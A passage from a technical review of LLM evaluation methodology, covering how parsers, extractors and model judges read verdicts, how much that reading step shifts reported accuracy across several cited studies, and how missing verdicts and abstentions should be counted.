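Their judges reliably opened with a verdict, however. When a judge doesn't, the formula can hide the missing verdict. If YES has a probability of 0.002 and NO 0.001, *p*(YES) is 0.67, although the judge was almost certain to write something else. The small Qwen3 judges that often didn't open with a verdict could easily produce numbers like these. An evaluator can catch such cases by saving the sum of the YES and NO probabilities with the score and treating the verdict as missing when that sum is low.

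## How much the reading step changes reported accuracy

Estimates of the reading step's effect range from almost nothing to about 80 percentage points. The cleanest way to measure it is to save a set of outputs, read them in two ways and compare the scores. Any difference must come from the reading step, because nothing else changes.

Suppose the second reading turns *a* items from "incorrect" to "correct" and *b* items from "correct" to "incorrect". With *N* items in total, the change in accuracy is:

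(*a* − *b*) / *N*

Accuracy therefore can't change by more than the share of items on which the two readings differ. If they agree on 99.9% of items, the scores are at most 0.1 percentage points apart. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so two readings can differ on 10% of items and still produce the same score. If all the errors favour one label, the score moves by 10 points.

### 68 models with their outputs held fixed

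Cichoń and Dmitruk ran the largest test of this kind. The models they tested inspected code for security flaws and wrote their own verdict lines, so the study covers reading a verdict but involved no judge.

The code came in pairs, each containing a function with a known vulnerability and the same function after developers had fixed it. A model's pair-correct score is the share of pairs in which it labels the first version vulnerable and the second not vulnerable. A model that labels every function vulnerable scores 0, even though half of its labels are correct.

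Each of the 68 models assessed 1,000 pairs, with a majority vote over three outputs per function. The researchers read these outputs with a parser and with three open-weight extractor models. The extractors received the full analysis and had to report whether it concluded that the function was vulnerable.

| Extractor | Median agreement with the parser | Median change in pair-correct | Range across models |
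|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.9% | +0.001 | −0.03 to +0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96.8% | +0.001 | −0.11 to +0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.9% | +0.001 | 0.00 to +0.17 |

The agreement figures cover only outputs with a verdict line. The text given to the extractors apparently included that line at the top, so high agreement isn't surprising. It shows that the extractors seldom contradict a clear verdict, but not that they would extract the same verdict from prose alone.

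For the typical model, the choice of reader changed the result on about one pair in 1,000. But the largest changes were big for this measure, because no model scored above 0.27 with the parser. On any one benchmark, the best and worst of the seven models the researchers ran through online services were only 0.07 to 0.18 apart.

### What happened to the exceptions

Extractor errors caused some of the large changes. When gpt-oss-120b's reading differed from the parser's, it had almost always read "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable". For Qwen3.6-27B, 450 of 728 such differences concerned the fixed function, where the error turns a correct pair into one with both versions flagged. The Qwen3.6 models, which did best under the parser, lost 0.06 to 0.11 with this extractor and at most 0.03 with the other two. GPT-5.2 fell from 0.111 to 0.064.

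An analysis that finds a function safe may still discuss how an attack would work. This could have caused the extractor's errors, but that is a guess. Whatever the cause, averaging over many outputs doesn't remove an error that is always in the same direction.

Other changes came from the parser. Ministral-3-8B often put its verdict in bold, as in `Verdict: **vulnerable**`, but the parser matched the word only if it came immediately after the colon. It missed the verdict for 14.1% of functions. A more tolerant pattern cut that to 0.5% and raised pair-correct from 0.083 to 0.114. VulnLLM-R-7B, a model trained for security work, wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable" for 27% of functions, a format it had learned in training. Its score was 0.07 with the parser and 0.12 with the extractors.

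Pair-correct rose most for the "abliterated" gpt-oss-20b, from 0.006 to between 0.16 and 0.18. This model's analysis often contradicted its verdict line. The increase is no evidence that the model could tell the two versions apart, because pair-correct can also rise when labels become more random. A model that flags functions at random with probability *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 when *p* = 1. The abliterated gpt-oss-20b's verdict line was almost always "vulnerable", and the extractors agreed with it on about 64% of outputs. Flagging 64% of functions at random would give 0.23, or about 0.21 after a majority vote of three, and both are higher than the extractors' scores.

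To correct for this, Cichoń and Dmitruk also subtract the share of pairs that a model gets exactly backwards. Random flagging then scores 0 on average at any value of *p*.

About 5,200 outputs, a little over 1% of the total, had no verdict line. The extractors' prompt offered only true or false, with no option for a missing conclusion. Each extractor returned a verdict for more than 99% of these outputs, split fairly evenly between the two labels. In a separate check with commercial extractors, Grok 4.3 returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs it received.

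The output limit affects how many verdicts are missing. GPT-5.2 produced no verdict line in 19.3% of its outputs with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 0.6% with 4,096, and 0% with 32,768. The verdict line was supposed to come first, so the model had presumably used up its tokens on reasoning before it began the answer. The effect on the score is less certain. Pair-correct was 0.067 with the lowest limit and 0.089 with the highest, but this comparison used only 90 pairs, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.022 to +0.067.

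A token limit that suits one model can be too low for another. DeepSeek-R1 still left out the verdict line in 11% of its outputs when the limit was 4,096 tokens.

### Multiple-choice answers

Parsers do worse when models have more freedom in how they answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) gave eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions under four kinds of prompt. They extracted the answers with 18 regular expressions and with xFinder, the trained extractor, and had people label 1,000 outputs by hand. The study tested answer extraction and did not use a model judge.

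The table gives agreement with the human labels as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when two readers always agree. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher accuracy on the MMLU-Redux benchmark was with xFinder than with the parser.

| Prompt | Parser's agreement with people | xFinder's agreement with people | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
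| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Reason first, then a fixed answer line | 84.3 | 89.7 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Fixed answer line only | 97.9 | 98.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

When the models only had to fill in an answer line, the two readers produced nearly the same scores. When the models reasoned first, switching readers changed the scores of five of the eight by 1.5 points or less, but raised those of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B by 5 to 6 points.

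Gaps of this size between reading methods can reverse a conclusion about prompting. Asking Mistral-7B to reason first lowered its measured accuracy from 55.2% to 53.0% when the parser extracted its answers, but raised it from 57.1% to 58.0% when xFinder did.

Some of xFinder's extra points may be undeserved. The annotators found no valid answer in 58 of the 1,000 outputs, and 29 of those came from the 250 in which the model reasoned before answering. In most of its disagreements with the annotators, xFinder returned an answer where they had found none.

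Molfese and colleagues tested whether xFinder was answering questions itself by giving it text that listed the options and said one was right, without naming it. The larger xFinder chose an option in 58.9% of cases on MMLU-Redux, and 68.2% of those choices matched the answer key. Random guessing among four options would match about 25% of the time. So the parser's score is probably too low for models that reason before answering, and xFinder's may be slightly too high.

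### Three models against human marks

*EuroLLM-22B* compares a parser and a panel of three model judges with a person who marked the same 1,200 answers. The answers came from three larger models, each given 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. The comparison mostly concerns answer extraction, although the judges extracted and assessed each answer in one step.

The prompt asked for "the answer is X". Even so, the parser put Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on school maths at 57%, when the human marks gave 92% and the judges 92.3%. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, it gave Gemma-3-27B 80%, exactly the same as the person and the judges. The averages over the four benchmarks show what this does to a comparison:

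| Model | Parser | Model judges | Human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 66.75% | 70.08% | 69.50% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 62.75% | 77.92% | 77.50% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.75% | 74.17% | 74.25% |

Gemma ranks first when the parser scores the answers but last when humans do. It followed the requested format most closely, while the other two models lost about 15 points each because the parser couldn't read answers in bold, italics or boxes.

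The developers had taken the parser from another project. The result is good evidence that a borrowed parser should be checked on each model before use, but a better pattern might have recovered much of the loss. The samples for individual benchmarks are also small. When scored with the parser, Gemma led Qwen on MMLU by one question.

### French thousands and Bengali digits

Number formats cause a similar problem in *MGSM*, a set of 250 school maths problems, each available in English and ten other languages. Many models seemed worse at maths in French than in English, which is odd because French has so much training data. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, another study of answer extraction, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) traced the gap to translation errors and to the parser. They tested each cause separately, so the parser's share is known.

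The parser removed commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, but French answers often use these marks the other way round. The parser therefore read "2.000", meaning two thousand, as 2, and a price of "18,00" as 1800. These misreadings were not parse failures, because the parser still returned a number. It also left Bengali digits as they were, so they never matched a key written in ordinary digits.

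The researchers replaced it with a parser that takes the last number in the response, handles these separators and converts Bengali digits. On the original questions, this alone raised GPT-5's score in French from 80% to 90%, and Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali from 45.2% to 86.4%. In 91 of the 121 combinations of model and language, the score didn't change.

The old parser also made the 12-billion-parameter Gemma look far better in Bengali than the 27-billion one, with 74.0% accuracy against 45.2%. With the new parser, the larger model leads by 5.6 points.

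No person checked these extractions, but a higher score is better evidence of accurate extraction here than in the vulnerability study, because a misread number will rarely match the right answer, while a misread binary verdict can easily raise the score.

### From 0.3% to 80% on the same outputs

The figure of about 80 points comes from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), which audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions and ten models. One of the benchmarks, RedSage-Bench, supplies three scoring rules and doesn't specify which is official. Exact match accepts an output only if it is the right letter alone. Prefix match accepts any output that begins with the right letter, and the third rule searches the text for the answer letter. All three rules apply to the tested model's answer.

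| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Letter search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 85.9% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 84.2% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-4 | 2.1% | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
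| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged gains 79.7 points when prefix match replaces exact match, because the model often gives the right letter and then keeps writing. Six of the ten models change by less than 2 points. The median change is 1.3 points, but the mean is about 23 because the other four models change much more.

RedSage-Qwen3, which comes from the same team as the benchmark, moves from seventh place to joint fourth.

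Several of the audit's other large effects had little to do with the reading step. Qwen3.6 first scored 0% on RedSage-Bench because the software stopped each output at the first line break, before the model had answered. On another benchmark, all requests to GPT-5.4 failed because the output limit was below the service's minimum. The program saved the error messages as answers, found a few stray letters in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%.

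For their own scores, Berriche and colleagues replaced the parsers with GPT-5.4, which extracted and judged each answer in one call. Over 486,620 grading calls, the judge returned valid JSON 100.00% of the time for multiple-choice questions and 99.99% for open-ended ones. Every parsed verdict was one of the two allowed labels.

The choice of reader mattered much more for the tested models' answers. GPT-5.4's label differed from a parser-based label in 50,456 multiple-choice cases, about 12% of the total. People checked 60 of these cases and another 60 outputs in which GPT-5.4 had found no answer, and judged GPT-5.4 right on 113 of the 120.

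### Why the estimates differ

The studies look much less contradictory when the typical change and the largest change are shown together. Some of the medians below are calculated from the published scores.

| Study | Comparison | Median change (points) | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | Parser and extractors, 68 models | 0.1 | 17 |
| Molfese and colleagues | Parser and xFinder, 8 models that reasoned first | 1.3 | 6.1 |
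| *EuroLLM-22B* | Parser and human marks, 12 model-benchmark combinations | 8 | 35 |
| Peter and colleagues | Old and new parser, 121 model-language combinations | 0 | 41.2 |
| Berriche and colleagues | Exact and prefix match, 10 models | 1.3 | 79.7 |

When outputs state the answer or verdict in the expected form, almost any parser or extractor finds it. Large changes occur when a model's usual output format does not match the rules used to read it. In two extreme cases, two parsers gave the same security-log outputs 0% and 76%, and an extractor recovered many answers from MedVision models. *EuroLLM-22B* has the highest median because its parser suited only one of the three models.

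Parser errors that affect only some models distort comparisons more than averages. Suppose these errors lower one model's reported accuracy by 30 points and leave the scores of nine others unchanged. The average across all ten falls by only 3 points, but each of the nine comparisons involving the affected model is off by 30 points.

Many changes in rank reflect score differences too small to mean much. In the zero-shot results from Molfese and colleagues, switching from the parser to xFinder reverses the order of Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, but the first and last are 0.8 points apart under one reader and 1.6 under the other. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared neighbouring models in their rankings on six benchmarks and could statistically separate only 3 of 36 pairs, even with the reader held fixed. Gemma's fall from first to last in the human-marked comparison is harder to dismiss,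 because the parser had lowered the other two models' scores by about 15 points each.

Berriche and colleagues also report that after they standardised the whole pipeline, nine of ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. This result can't be attributed to the reading step alone, because they also changed prompts and generation settings and produced new outputs.

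### One judge for every tested model

Most of this evidence comes from tested models' answers, and each model formats its answers in its own way. In a judged benchmark, the same judge usually writes all the verdicts, so a mismatch between its formatting and the parser affects every tested model, often to a similar degree.

Suppose the parser loses a share *f* of the judge's "correct" verdicts and the program counts them as wrong. A true accuracy of *A* then becomes *A*(1 − *f*). If *f* = 0.2 for both models, true accuracies of 60% and 50% drop to 48% and 40%. Both scores are far too low and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the models stay in the same order.

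The GPT-4o judge that put "Judgement" in bold on Humanity's Last Exam seems to fit this pattern. One model's scores before and after the fix imply that the parser had missed about 44% of the "yes" verdicts overall and 46% of those on maths questions.

The ranking of tested models can change if *f*, the share of "correct" verdicts the parser loses, depends on the model. For example, long responses may lead the judge to write more and reach its output limit more often. If the parser loses 30% of the "correct" verdicts for the stronger model and 10% for the weaker one, scores of 60% and 50% become 42% and 45%. Rankings of judges and comparisons between papers that used different judges are at greater risk, because judges differ in how they write their verdicts, as tested models differ in how they write their answers in answer extraction.

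None of these studies compared different ways of reading the same set of judge-written prose verdicts across many tested models. The evidence suggests that the reading step changes reported accuracy slightly when judges reliably return a label in a fixed format. When judges reason in prose, the evidence suggests only that the change can be large.

### How to measure it for one benchmark

An evaluator who has the judge's full texts can measure the effect for a particular benchmark without rerunning the tested models or the judge.

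1. Run the benchmark's parser on every saved text, then run a reader of a different kind, such as an extractor that may return "no verdict".
2. For each tested model, have people read the items on which the two readers differ, or a random sample if there are too many. They should record the verdict that the text commits to, without seeing the reference answer or the name of the tested model.
3. Have them also read a random sample of items on which the readers agree, since both can make the same mistake.
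4. Calculate *a* and *b* separately for each tested model, treating the human reading as the second one, and scale up the counts from any samples.
5. Recalculate the ranking, and resample the questions many times to see which differences between models persist.

The third step needs relatively few readings. If people find no errors in 300 randomly chosen items, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Reading 300 items takes two and a half hours at half a minute each. The 1% limit applies only to the pool the sample came from, so an evaluator who wants the same assurance for each of ten models needs 300 items from each.

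If no model's score moves by more than *x* points, two models that were more than 2*x* points apart can't change places. A reading error of 2 points therefore can't reorder models that are 5 points apart, but it can reorder leaders separated by half a point. The evaluator also has to set the rule for missing verdicts before comparing the readers.

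## How missing verdicts and abstentions should be counted

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. The reading step finds no verdict for 1% of model A's answers and 12% of model B's, and the judge accepts 80% of the rest for each model. The models tie at 80% if the evaluator excludes the missing verdicts, but model A leads by almost nine points, 79.2% to 70.4%, if the evaluator counts them as wrong.

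| Rule for missing verdicts | Model A | Model B | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 79.2% | 70.4% | None would have been "correct" |
| Drop them | 80% | 80% | They would have split like the readable ones |
| Guess between the two labels | 79.7% on average | 76.4% on average | Half would have been "correct" |
| Retry the judge | Depends on the new verdicts | Depends on the new verdicts | A new verdict can stand in for the lost one |
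| Report them separately | 80%, with 1% missing | 80%, with 12% missing | None |

Apart from separate reporting, these rules all fill in the same unknown number. Let *m* be the share of verdicts that are missing, *r* the accuracy on the readable items and *q* the share of missing verdicts that would have been "correct". Then:

accuracy = (1 − *m*) · *r* + *m* · *q*

Counting missing verdicts as wrong sets *q* to 0. Dropping them sets *q* equal to *r*, so *m* has no effect on the score.

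Replacing an unreadable answer with a random guess is a practice from multiple-choice benchmarks. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes it as the standard fallback there. With four options, a model gets credit for about a quarter of its unreadable answers, which is what someone who knew nothing would score. Guessing makes less sense for a judge's binary verdicts, because it pulls every score towards 50% and can give a different result each time.

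In Nowak and colleagues' own protocol, the model writes out its full answer and a program picks the option closest in meaning. If the program can't find a final answer, it uses the last sentence of the output. They rarely needed this fallback, but as described, it would return an option even when the last sentence is "I can't answer this".

Retrying can replace a missing verdict with a real one. If failures are independent, one retry cuts a 12% failure rate to 1.4%, and a second cuts it to 0.2%. But a judge that refuses to assess a harmful response will probably refuse again. Retrying can also change the result. Suppose a judge would accept an answer half the time, but half of its rejections run past the output limit. An evaluator who retries until a verdict appears will record "correct" two times out of three.

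### The best and worst cases

Nobody knows *q* without examining the missing items, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The accuracy therefore lies between these two values:

- lowest: (1 − *m*) · *r*
- highest: (1 − *m*) · *r* + *m*

The lower and upper bounds on accuracy always differ by *m*. Model A's accuracy is between 79.2% and 80.2%, and model B's is between 70.4% and 82.4%. B could be anywhere from 9.8 points behind A to 3.2 points ahead.

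For B to beat A, more than 96 of B's 120 missing verdicts would have to have been "correct", assuming that A's ten missing verdicts would have split like its readable ones. That is possible, and the evaluator can check whether it is true.

The same reasoning works for ratings, with the lowest and highest possible ratings in place of 0 and 1. On a scale of 1 to 10, losing 12% of the ratings means the true average could lie anywhere in a range 1.08 points wide.

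These limits account only for missing verdicts, not for any readable verdicts that were misread or for the somewhat different score that another 1,000 questions would have produced.

### What Inspect does by default

Inspect drops an item from the average if it can't parse the judge's grade. According to UK AISI, it queries each judge only once. Evaluators can turn on retries for errors such as a failed request, but Inspect doesn't treat an unreadable grade as an error. These retries can rerun the whole item, in which case the tested model also generates a new answer.

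Inspect records how many items it scored and how many it could not. These counts can leave out some missing grades if the evaluator runs each question several times, because Inspect averages the runs for each question before counting. For example, if a question has one run graded correct and another with no readable grade, it scores 1.0 by default and adds nothing to the unscored count. The missing grade is still visible in that run's record.

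An evaluator can also use a panel of judges. A grade then needs votes from more than half the panel, and UK AISI specifies that an unreadable grade doesn't lower that threshold. If one of three judges returns nothing readable and the other two disagree, Inspect leaves the item unscored. An older option uses the most common grade instead.

Other software uses different rules. A version of the SimpleQA grader written in Go, documented on pkg.go.dev, copies OpenAI's prompt and records any reply other than A, B or C as a failure of the judge. NeMo Skills used to count a missing verdict as a wrong answer, while *PRIMEAPE*, which tests the judge itself, counts it as the judge's error. Two papers that report "accuracy" may therefore have counted missing verdicts in opposite ways.

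### Verdicts that go missing for a reason

Dropping missing verdicts is fair only if they resemble the readable ones, as they do when a server fails on one request in a hundred regardless of content. Statisticians call such data "missing completely at random".

Statisticians use the term "missing at random", which is easily confused with "missing completely at random", when the losses depend only on things the evaluator has recorded. Suppose a tested model writes 800 short responses and 200 long ones. The judge would accept 90% of the short responses and 50% of the long ones, but it hits its output limit before giving a verdict on half of the long ones, regardless of whether it would have accepted them. Dropping the missing verdicts gives 770 accepted out of 900, or 85.6%. This is higher than the true figure of 82% because the long responses are accepted less often and half of them are left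 out of the average.

The evaluator can correct this by counting each readable long response twice. That gives 720 plus 100 correct out of 1,000, which is 82%. This method is called inverse-probability weighting because each item's weight is 1 divided by the chance that an item like it is readable.

Weighting fails if verdicts are "missing not at random", meaning that the chance of losing a verdict depends on the verdict itself, even among responses of the same length. For example, a judge may write more when it rejects an answer, because it has to explain the mistake, and so hit its limit more often. The long responses with readable verdicts would then look better than those with missing verdicts, and counting them twice would still overstate the score.

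A statistical test can show that verdicts go missing more often in one recorded group than in another, but not whether the missing verdicts within a group would have resembled the rest. Evaluators have an advantage over researchers whose survey respondents never replied, because the judge's text usually still exists and a person can read it.

### Three studies with missing answers

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts in a conversation affect its next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. They answered either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 exchanges whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. The parser found no verdict in 5,965 of 84,088 responses (7.09%).

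The losses varied by conversation history and by model. In fresh conversations, 9.71% of responses were unreadable, compared with 6.29% after a run of mostly "no" answers. Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, accounted for about two-thirds of the losses, while DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 4 of 8,190 verdicts.

When Temkit dropped the unreadable responses, the overall effect was −0.17 standard deviations. By its formula, a negative number means a shift away from the earlier answers, although the paper's summary describes a pull towards them. Temkit then filled in every missing verdict in the way that would shrink the effect most, which gave −0.025, and again in the way that would enlarge it most, which gave −0.32.

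The range is so wide because the average shift was only about 5 percentage points, while 7% of the verdicts were missing. Either extreme is unlikely, since every missing verdict would have to move the result in the same direction. The effect has the same direction at both extremes, but its size ranges from almost nothing to nearly double the published figure.

Misreadings also affected this result. Temkit's first parser had more patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked for "no" first. A more balanced parser changed 1,643 verdicts from "no" to "yes" and moved the effect from −0.14 to −0.17 on the data collected by then. Filling in the missing verdicts would not have revealed that error.

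The other two studies concern the outputs of tested models rather than judges, but the counting problem is the same. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) examined whether 16 models avoid tasks in subjects where they are weak. It counted a "confident failure" when a model attempted such a task by itself and got it wrong. In one condition the model decided whether to go ahead, and in another, outside software enforced limits based on the model's earlier scores.

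| Treatment of missing records | Confident failures, model decides | Confident failures, software decides | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Counted as wrong | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |

Much of the missing data came from failed requests to the companies hosting the models, not from unreadable answers. Wang puts these failures at 28% of the task components in this analysis. Elsewhere Wang reports 3% to 4% of records for the models Wang kept, so the two figures probably cover different sets of records. A failed request is not evidence of whether a model is overconfident, so 55.5% is better read as a stress test than as a second estimate.

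Counting missing records as failures also makes a relative reduction in the failure rate look smaller, even when both conditions lose the same share of records. Suppose the true failure rates are 60% and 20%, a reduction of 67%. If a fifth of the records are missing in each condition and the evaluator counts them all as failures, the rates become 68% and 36%, and the reduction falls to 47%.

The weighted result matches the one with missing records dropped. This is mildly reassuring but not conclusive, because weighting uses only recorded features. When Wang allowed for a moderate amount of data missing not at random, the reduction could be anywhere from 12.3% to 77.8%.

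In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026), three models recommended apartments from lists of 120. Lo varied whether the request included a name suggesting the renter's race or mentioned a housing voucher. The parser failed on 209 of 6,840 requests. For the main model, it failed on 4.74% of requests with neither cue and 2.37% of those with one set of names, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

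Lo found that the renter's identity had almost no effect, then tested that conclusion by filling in the missing answers with extreme values. For example, mentioning a voucher lowered one measure of the recommended rents by $24 a month. With the extreme values filled in, the change ranged from a $126 decrease to a $101 increase. All the ranges Lo reports for these comparisons include zero.

Lo takes this as support for the finding of no effect, but the support is weak. A range that includes zero shows that the missing answers could hide a difference as well as create one. Excluding zero would support a finding of an effect, but a finding of no effect needs the whole range to be close to zero. Here it extends to as much as $140 a month, which would matter to a renter.

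The same method works much better for Lo's main result. When asked directly, the main model recommended an apartment that was worse than another on the list 39.0% of the time. ("Worse" means no better on rent, commute or number of bedrooms, and worse on at least one.) The extreme fillings gave 37.8% and 41.0%. Only about 3% of answers were missing, so filling them in changes a result this large very little.

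### Three kinds of non-answer

All of these calculations treat a blank as a verdict that exists but is unknown. That is true of a parse failure, but often not of an abstention.

| Non-answer | Invented example | What the evaluator knows |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model abstains | "I don't know when the canal opened." | The model gave no answer, so there is nothing to recover |
| The judge abstains | "I can't tell whether these dates refer to the same event." | The tested model answered, but this judge gave no verdict |
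| Parse failure | "The year matches, so I would accept this." | The judge gave a verdict that the parser missed |

A better parser helps only with the last of these. If the judge abstains, the evaluator needs another judge or a person. Many of Temkit's unreadable responses began with phrases like "This depends on", so at least some were abstentions. Filling in "yes" or "no" for them helps find the limits of the result, but it doesn't recover what the judge's response meant.

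Inspect's codes for the reason behind a score separate some of these cases. If the tested model is at fault, the code can be a refusal, an empty response or an invalid format. If the judge is at fault, Inspect uses a single code for the lack of a usable verdict, which covers both abstentions and parse failures. The evaluator can separate these two later because Inspect keeps the judge's text. Inspect's default averaging over repeated runs turns the "no answer" label into an ordinary zero, so a refusal then looks the same as a wrong answer.

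How much to penalise a tested model for abstaining depends on what the score is meant to measure. The model in the earlier *SimpleQA Verified* example scored 0.67 with 60 correct answers, 20 wrong and 20 questions declined. A model that guessed on those 20 and got them all wrong would score 0.60, and it would be less useful to anyone who might act on a wrong answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, reports only the share of correct answers because it is easier to interpret, and that share is 60% for both models.

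Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* reports the shares of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions alongside the combined score, so readers can apply their own penalty. But if the first model's 20 "not attempted" labels were really parse failures, its advantage could come entirely from the judge's formatting.

### Classifying abstentions first

An evaluator can keep the categories apart by making two passes over each response:

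1. A classifier, which can be a model, decides whether the tested model committed to an answer. It returns "answered", "declined" or "empty", and does not assess correctness.
2. The judge sees only the responses labelled "answered". It returns "correct", "incorrect" or "cannot judge", and the program records a parse failure if it finds none of these.

Suppose this produces the following counts for 1,000 responses:

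| Outcome | Responses |
|---|---|
| Declined | 80 |
| Empty | 20 |
| Correct | 690 |
| Incorrect | 170 |
| Judge abstained | 10 |
| Parse failure | 30 |

The 100 declined and empty responses contain no correct answer, so only 40 outcomes are unknown, and the share of correct answers lies between 69% and 73%. A program that put all 140 cases into one category would have to report a range of 69% to 83%. Checking for abstention first narrows the range by ten points, even though it recovers no missing verdicts.

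The first pass can also make errors. For example, "I'm not certain, but probably 1869" is an answer, but a classifier that reacts to the hedge would label it "declined" and keep it from the judge. The classifier's instructions therefore need to cover hedged answers, and a person should check some of the responses labelled "declined". If the classifier's own output can't be read, the item should count as a parse failure, not an abstention. Empty responses also need to be checked, because either a failed request or a model that wrote nothing can produce one.

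Both passes can share one call if the judge fills in separate fields for whether the model answered and whether the answer was right. Separate calls cost more but prevent the judge's opinion of the answer from influencing its decision about whether the model answered.

### Should unreadable output count against the tested model?

The case for a penalty is strongest when another program will use the output, because following the format is then part of the task. If a model has to return an order number in a set field and puts it in a sentence instead, the order fails.

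Dropping unreadable answers can also reward a model for producing them. Suppose a model gets 90% of 700 easy questions right and 30% of 300 hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 72%. If it rambles unreadably on the hard questions and the evaluator drops those answers, its score rises to 90%. Counting them as wrong removes the incentive, because the score then falls to 63%.

The argument against the penalty is that it often measures the parser. A person can easily read an answer in bold, but the parser in *EuroLLM-22B* lowered two models' scores by about 15 points, mostly because of that kind of formatting. Formatting should not affect a maths score. Models also learn different formats during training, so a penalty can favour models from the same developer as the benchmark.

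Each argument is right about a different measurement, and an evaluator can report both: the accuracy of the answers, measured with a tolerant parser, and the share of answers in the requested format, measured with a strict one. If the evaluation needs a single score, penalizing format errors is reasonable only when the prompt stated the format clearly and the parser accepts everything the prompt allows.

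The evaluator shouldn't penalise the tested model for the judge's formatting. Dropping items without a verdict isn't entirely safe either, because the tested model can affect how often the judge fails. A very long response may push the judge past its output limit, and a harmful one may make it refuse. If 12% of model B's verdicts are missing for such reasons, dropping those items hides how often B's responses caused the judge to fail. The evaluator should report the share of missing verdicts for each tested model, and treat a ranking as unsettled if the ranges between the models' worst-case and best-case scores overlap.

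Choosing the rule before seeing the scores is also important. In the example with models A and B, someone who wanted B to look good could drop the missing verdicts, someone who didn't could count them as wrong, and both could defend the choice afterwards. Jhang (2026) fixed the rules for missing data before the formal tests began in *Hearsay or Fact?*, a study of how models update probabilities. An evaluator can do the same and, like Ayyagari, decide in advance what share of missing verdicts will stop the run.

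## Whether more judges and agreement checks catch the errors

Unlike missing verdicts, misread and mistaken ones look like any other label, so many evaluators add another model to catch them. There are three common designs, and they catch different errors:

| Design | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers extract the verdict from the same judge's text | A verdict that one reader missed or misread | The judge's own mistakes, and texts that both readers misread |
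| Several judges assess the same answer and vote | A mistake that only a minority of the judges make | A mistake most of them share, or a fault in the parser they share |
| A second-level judge reviews the first judge's text and may change the verdict | Faulty reasoning, or a verdict that contradicts it | Mistakes the reviewer would also make, and anything the parser does afterward |

If the judge of the Suez question wrongly accepts 1859, two readers of its text will both report "correct", and both will have read it accurately. A panel of judges could outvote this one, and a reviewer could notice that the right answer is 1869.

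If the judge instead rejects 1859 and a parser finds "correct" inside "incorrect", a second reader would disagree with the parser and expose the bug. A panel wouldn't help if all its verdicts went through the same parser, because three "incorrect" verdicts would be recorded as a unanimous "correct". A second-level judge would find nothing wrong with the judgment, because the error happens after the first judge finishes writing.

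So only a second reading directly tests the reading step, as when MedVision ran an extractor on the responses its parser had rejected.

### How shared errors escape a check

Suppose two readers each misread 2% of 10,000 binary verdicts, which is 200 errors each. If their errors are independent, the chance that both misread the same item is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. If their errors are correlated, the chance is:

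P(both wrong) = *p*² + *ρ* · *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the error rate of each reader and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if one reader's errors say nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always misread the same items. At a correlation of 0.5, the result is:

0.02² + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0004 + 0.0098 = 0.0102, or about 1%

When both readers misread a binary verdict, they return the same wrong label, so an agreement check doesn't flag it.

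| Out of 10,000 items | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers wrong | 4 | 102 |
| Readers disagree | 392 | 196 |
| First reader's 200 errors that the check flags | 196 | 98 |
| Agreement rate | 96.1% | 98.0% |

The correlated readers agree more often, even though the check misses half of the first reader's errors. The agreement rate alone doesn't show this, because two independent readers with error rates of 1% each would disagree on 198 items, almost the same as the 196 in the table. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read items on which the readers agree.

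The 0.5 is only an illustration, and the studies below measured correlations between judges, not between readers. Still, readers that work the same way are likely to make the same errors. Two parsers that look for "correct" first will misread the same texts, and two extractors may both re-judge the case. A strict parser and an extractor have less in common, but a planted "GRADE: C" that the judge quotes could still mislead both.

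### Juries of similar judges

Correlation limits voting in the same way. *SLMJury* gives this formula for the variance of the voted error in a panel of *K* judges:

variance = (1/*K*) · *ε*(1 − *ε*) · [1 + (*K* − 1) · *ρ̄*]

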